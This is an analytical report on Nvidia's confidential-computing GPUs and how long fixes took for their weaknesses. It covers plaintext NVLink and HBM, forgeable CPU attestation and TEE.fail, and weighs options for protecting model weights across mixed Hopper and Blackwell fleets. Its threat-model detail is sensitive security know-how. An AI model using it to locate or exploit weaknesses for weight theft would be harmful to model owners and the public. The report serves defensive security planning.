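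Three of the starting dates come from Nvidia's (2024) release notes for general access to Hopper's CC mode, which listed the one-GPU limit, the lack of direct memory access and the missing key rotation. Nvidia wrote that assigning a second GPU to a CVM would "produce undefined behavior". Microsoft made H100 CVMs generally available on its Azure cloud seven months later, in September 2024.

Protected PCIe, which lets one CVM use all eight Hopper GPUs, appeared in Nvidia's notes for the R550 driver in June 2024. Nvidia announced its general availability on 23 April 2025, according to *Confidential Compute*, an index of the company's posts. Hopper customers waited 14 months after general access for a supported way to protect a model too large for one GPU.

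Nvidia does not seem to have published a launch date for the eight-GPU mode on the B200, but driver support must have arrived between November 2025 and March 2026. Nvidia's operations guide of November 2025 covered only single-GPU passthrough and Protected PCIe. Nertney (2026), in *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing*, added instructions for Blackwell on 7 January. On 3 March the cloud company Corvex completed a production deployment of B200 servers with encrypted traffic between GPUs, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026). Corvex said it was among the first companies to do this, so most customers probably waited longer.

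### Where the 31 months went

Nvidia announced Blackwell about eight months after the white paper and took another ten months to ship it in volume. The eight-GPU confidential mode then took up to 13 months more. Every B200 sold in 2025 had the encryption circuits, but customers could not use them in CC mode because the driver allowed only one GPU per CVM. Nvidia called that limit temporary in August 2025.

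Support in other software also took time. In August 2025, Intel hosts still needed a vendor-modified Linux kernel. By 2026, Nvidia's reference design for Confidential Containers ran on standard Ubuntu 25.10 with both Intel and AMD CPUs, although it still needed patches to QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machines. Server makers test these combinations before recommending them. Lenovo's guide to CC mode on its ThinkSystem servers, by Hailu, was still about Hopper when she updated it on 27 March 2026.

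An unexpected flaw would probably take longer to fix than the 31 months. Nvidia's engineers knew that Hopper's links were slow to encrypt long before the public did, and chip design takes years, so they must have begun work on Blackwell's link encryption before the white paper appeared. This is also why Nvidia announced TEE-I/O less than a month after the February 2024 release notes.

Someone who discovers a flaw in December 2026 would have no such head start. Rubin was in full production by March (Nvidia 2026), so a major change would have to wait for a later design. In March 2025, Nvidia scheduled the next architecture, Feynman, for 2028. A small repair might come sooner. Nvidia revised Blackwell's manufacturing masks in 2024 to improve yields and still began volume shipments around the end of that year. However, a revised chip would not fix GPUs that are already installed.

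The delay between shipping a GPU and supporting its CC mode seems to be shrinking. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in October 2022 and made its CC mode generally available 16 months later. Support took about seven months for a single B200 and up to 13 for eight B200s. The delay for Rubin was very short. 界面新闻 reported on 21 October 2026 that Nvidia had extended support to eight-GPU Rubin servers, and Patrizio reported the same month that CoreWeave was offering the Rubin rack. The eight-GPU servers may have shipped a little earlier or later than the racks, and an announcement of support doesn't prove that a customer could use it that day.

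### The cases by kind of fix

The next table sorts the main limitations by what somebody has to change.

| Limitation | What has to change | Who has to act | Can an H100 server get the fix? | Time since first notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving programs stall on small copies | Application software | The model's operator | Yes | Patches available by mid-2026 |
| One GPU per CVM | Driver and firmware | Nvidia, then the server's operator | Yes, with all eight GPUs | 14 months |
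| No key rotation | Driver | Nvidia | Yes on one GPU; not on eight by August 2025 | Up to 18 months on one GPU |
| Plaintext queue headers and signals | Driver and firmware | Nvidia | Yes, if Nvidia writes it | Still open in the 2026 study |
| Plaintext links between GPUs | GPU and driver | Nvidia, then the buyer | No | 31 months |
| No direct GPU access to CVM memory | GPU, CPU, any PCIe switch, Linux and driver | Nvidia, CPU makers, server makers and Linux developers | No | 33 months, unfinished |
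| No CVMs on Grace CPUs | New software mode | Nvidia | Does not apply | 31 months after launch |
| Plaintext HBM | GPU | Nvidia, then the buyer | No | Three years, no fix announced |
| Forgeable CPU attestation | CPU | Intel and AMD, then the buyer | Only with a new CPU | 13 months, no fix announced |

The need for new silicon doesn't fully explain these delays. Protected PCIe needed no new silicon but still took 14 months, about as long as Blackwell customers waited for eight-GPU support after the hardware shipped. TEE-I/O has taken the longest of the fixes under way, and it depends on work from the most companies. Blackwell GPUs and suitable server CPUs are already on sale, and the remaining work is in Linux, firmware and Nvidia's driver.

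Software can sometimes replace missing hardware, as it does on the Grace racks, but nobody outside Nvidia seems to have tested whether the bare-metal mode protects as much as a CVM.

The manufacturers have announced no fix for plaintext HBM or forged CPU attestation. Both involve physical attacks that the manufacturers consider out of scope. The manufacturers therefore have no deadline for fixing either weakness, and holders of model weights can't count on the next generation to remove them.

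### How long the old GPUs stay

A fix in new chips protects weights only when they run on those chips. Company accounts give a rough idea of how long older servers stay in use. In 2025, Microsoft and Alphabet depreciated servers over up to six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon had cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five. A company that bought H100 servers in mid-2024 would fully depreciate them in 2029 or 2030. If it replaced them in December 2026, it would have to write off 50 per cent of the purchase price on a five-year schedule or 58 per cent on a six-year one, less whatever it earned by selling them.

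Depreciation schedules are accounting estimates, and a company may scrap a server sooner or run it longer. Borrowing makes early replacement harder, because lenders expect the GPUs to keep earning rent until the loan is repaid. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *How to Price a GPU Loan*, report that Oracle, Meta and now Google have turned to debt to pay for AI infrastructure, and they expect more than $7 trillion of such debt by 2029. If an owner sells an H100 server, it keeps its weaknesses, and the buyer may put other companies' models on it.

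Public figures allow only a rough estimate of how many GPUs of each generation are in service. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put lifetime sales of Hopper at 4 million GPUs and forecast sales of 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026. He counted each newer package as two GPUs because it contains two large dies, so the forecast amounts to about 10 million packages. If Nvidia met that forecast and nobody scrapped a GPU, Hopper would make up about 29 per cent of all packages.

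Hopper's share of computing capacity is smaller than its share of packages, because a B200 reads its memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100. Counting each newer package as 2.4 H100s gives Hopper 14 per cent, and Rubin's higher speed would reduce that further. The estimate leaves out China and doesn't show how many GPUs run in CC mode, a figure nobody seems to publish. A GPU of any generation exposes its weights to the server's administrators when CC mode is off.

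The newest models don't always run on the best-protected hardware. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at Oracle. If those GPUs were in Grace Blackwell racks, Nvidia listed no confidential computing support for them until late October 2026, after OpenAI had put the model into service.

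### A flaw in the Hopper half of a fleet

Suppose an AI company runs 60 servers with eight H100s each and 40 with eight B200s each, all in CC mode, and a research team publishes a cheap, reliable probe for Hopper's NVLink. Nobody has reported such a probe, but it would exploit a weakness that Nvidia already acknowledges and that only a new GPU can remove. The B200s would be unaffected because they encrypt their links.

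The company's best response is to move its most valuable weights to the B200 servers. If its leading model occupies 24 H100 servers, and memory speed roughly determines how fast the model runs, ten B200 servers can do the same work. The models already on those ten can move to the vacated H100 servers, as long as each fits in the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory on an eight-GPU server. Total capacity hardly changes, and the move mostly takes engineering time to test each model on its new hardware. Copying weights to the GPUs takes under a minute, but erasing every old copy, including backups and training checkpoints, may take much longer.

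Swapping works until the valuable models need more capacity than the 40 B200 servers can provide. A company with few newer GPUs, or whose models are all equally valuable, has to buy or rent more. If it rents, it would also have to check the provider's other protections, because encrypted links add little security to a B200 server that the provider runs with CC mode off.

A model that stays on H100s and fits on one GPU can run in single-GPU passthrough mode, which sends nothing over NVLink. At 8 bits per parameter, the limit is about 80 billion parameters, minus the room the key-value cache needs.

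A larger model could be split by layers among several CVMs with one GPU each, since Nvidia has supported several such CVMs on one server since August 2025. Each CVM would encrypt its activations and pass them to the next through the CPU. A model with 400 gigabytes of weights would need six H100s, and so five hand-offs. At Hopper's 3 gigabytes per second, the 131 megabytes of activations from an 8,000-token prompt would take about 43 milliseconds to leave one GPU and another 43 to enter the next. Five hand-offs would add at least 0.4 seconds before the first word of the answer. That delay would be tolerable for many uses, but nobody appears to have published a test of this arrangement.

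If part of the fleet still runs with CC mode off, turning it on would probably protect more weights than any of these changes, but it has drawbacks. Nvidia advises that with older versions of QEMU the host needs twice as much memory as its virtual machines can use. CC mode also rules out Multi-Instance GPU, a feature that divides one GPU among several customers, so a cloud company could no longer rent out slices of GPUs on those servers. Verma and Drean, writing for Tinfoil (2026), put the increase in time between tokens on Blackwell at anywhere from about 1 per cent with adapted serving software to more than 100 per cent when an unadapted program handles few requests at once.

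The company can also make the probe harder to install. It could keep the H100 servers that hold sensitive models in one locked room, check their boards against reference photographs, seal the cases, and require two people to be present whenever a case is opened. The two-person rule doubles the labour for each repair. A guard post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, whether it protects ten servers or a thousand, so guards cost less per server at large sites. These measures don't help a model company whose weights are in a customer's building, because the guards there work for the customer.

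In that building, attestation policy is the model company's main means of control. Nvidia's Protected PCIe attestation covers the GPUs, the switches and their settings, so a key broker can identify a Hopper server in that mode and withhold the keys to valuable models while still releasing the keys to other models. Each GPU has its own certificate, so the broker can also accept only listed GPUs. Nvidia's 2026 reference design for running proprietary models on customers' servers relies on such a key-release service, so policy changes take effect without a site visit.

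If the holder of the weights refuses keys to Hopper servers, customers who own only those servers lose the model until they buy new ones. Refusing a key also does not erase weights already in GPU memory, and a customer could copy the traffic before the server next needs a key.

For some models, the company may decide to accept the risk. Matching the speed of all 60 H100 servers would take 25 B200 servers, which would cost $12.5 million at an assumed price of $500,000 each. If theft of a model would cost the company $1 billion, replacement pays for itself only if it reduces the chance of theft by more than 1.25 percentage points over the servers' remaining life. A loss that large is conceivable for a leading model. VentureBeat cites Epoch AI research showing that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which could soon bring billion-dollar training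 runs.

This calculation includes only the company's own losses. A thief who removes a model's safeguards could use it to harm other people, so a company that considers only its own money will accept more risk than the public would want. At the same price and speed ratio, replacing 100,000 H100s would take about 5,200 B200 servers and cost $2.6 billion, so a company that large would do better to move its most valuable weights to a small protected part of the fleet.

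Switching between Hopper and Blackwell did not protect against TEE.fail, because servers for both use the same vulnerable CPUs. The only quick responses were to change attestation policy and control physical access, and that is still true more than a year later.

### What the guidance asks for

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic attackers, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, level 4 the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. RAND recommends confidential computing to protect weights in use, along with measures such as keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access, and hardening the interfaces that users reach a model through.

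The Hopper weaknesses matter most at RAND's higher security levels. CC mode on an H100 removes a dishonest administrator's easiest routes to the weights, which is a large part of reaching level 3. Recording plaintext from NVLink or HBM takes the skills and equipment that RAND associates with levels 4 and 5. Blackwell closes the NVLink route but leaves the HBM route open. TEE.fail is harder to assign to a level, because its equipment costs less than $1,000 and an insider could plausibly use it. A confidential server outside guarded premises may therefore fall short of level 3 until CPU makers change how they encrypt memory.

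AI companies have supported confidential computing in principle for several years. In May 2024, OpenAI called for weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU and to be released only to authorised hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for confidential inference services and their security risks. More recently, Nvidia has said that Dell and SpaceXAI use CC mode on Blackwell to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and Apple plans to use Nvidia GPUs to expand Private Cloud Compute, its confidential service for AI requests. The AI company Cohere plans to build the bare-metal mode into its Model Vault. These statements show that companies are willing to use the technology, but not how many of their most valuable weights it protects.

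Bare metal could be especially useful to model companies that rent from many providers. 林 (2026), in *NVIDIAがコンフィデンシャル・ベアメタルを発表、RubinやDSX OSで築く機密AI基盤*, explains that frontier developers cannot find enough power and GPUs in their own facilities or with a single cloud, so they also rent from smaller specialists. Virtual machines slow them down somewhat and stop them from using their own operating system and drivers on the host. Bare metal gives them that control, but they take on more of the engineering, including promptly installing security fixes that a provider's staff might otherwise handle.

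Most large developers also use chips that Nvidia doesn't make. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that OpenAI has agreements with Broadcom and AMD. Google's own AI chips, the TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing when the essay appeared. A thief can target the least protected copy, so moving a model from H100s to B200s achieves little if the same weights also run on unprotected chips. The most useful response may be to keep the most valuable model on fewer types of hardware, even if that reduces capacity.

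On any chip, an operator can limit how fast data leaves the servers, since a terabyte of weights is far larger than the text a model produces. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had begun to use such limits. In Yin and Wang's tests, one GPU in CC mode wrote about 5,500 tokens per second, or some 22 kilobytes of text. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 17 months to leave. If the operator allowed ten times the normal traffic, it would still take more than seven weeks, which would give monitoring a good chance of detecting the theft. The limit has to apply to the whole site, because an attacker with access to many servers could take a different piece from each. A limit does nothing against a probe on a circuit board, because the stolen data never crosses the operator's network.

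### How much the delay matters

Security specialists can reasonably object that the wait for new silicon matters little in practice, because most thieves never touch the server. RAND describes 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories, one of which is unauthorised physical access. The others include stolen passwords, software flaws, bribed or coerced staff, and supply-chain tampering. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which VentureBeat cites, found that 97 per cent of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls, so a thief would not need to decode NVLink traffic to steal their weights.

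Hopper already protects against some remote attacks. An intruder who takes over the host cannot read the CVM or the GPU's protected memory, and Blackwell's new circuits add little against that attacker. Neither generation helps when the flaw is inside the protected boundary. Nvidia states that Confidential Containers do not cover vulnerabilities in applications, or network and storage security outside the enclave. A company with $12.5 million to spend on protecting its weights might therefore gain more from better access controls and monitoring than from replacing its H100 servers.

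That argument is strong for a company that runs its models on its own guarded sites, but much weaker where the weights are on a customer's premises, because there the possible thief controls the building and can work on the server undisturbed. Nvidia's current marketing encourages this kind of deployment. Elsiejang1 notes that US policy is moving towards exporting complete AI systems, which would put more weights in foreign data centres. As these deployments grow, past breaches become a worse guide to how the next theft will happen. Even a company with good remote security would then have to care whether its customers' servers contain H100s or B200s.

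The other objection is that the record is too short to support a rule. Nvidia has replaced a confidential GPU generation only twice, and nobody has yet measured Rubin independently. Hopper was the first attempt, so some of its delays came from one-time work by Nvidia, Intel, AMD and the Linux developers. The short wait for Rubin support is consistent with that. The 31 months for encrypted links is therefore only one observation to plan with, and the next wait could easily be half as long.

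Faster software would not shorten the rest of the repair process. If engineers discover a flaw after finalizing a chip's design, the fix still has to wait for another design, and owners of existing servers still have to decide when to replace them. If a flaw in Rubin were found now and the fix arrived with Feynman in 2028, the first Feynman buyers would have waited about two years for it. A company that bought Rubin servers in 2027 and kept them for six years would run the flawed machines until 2033.
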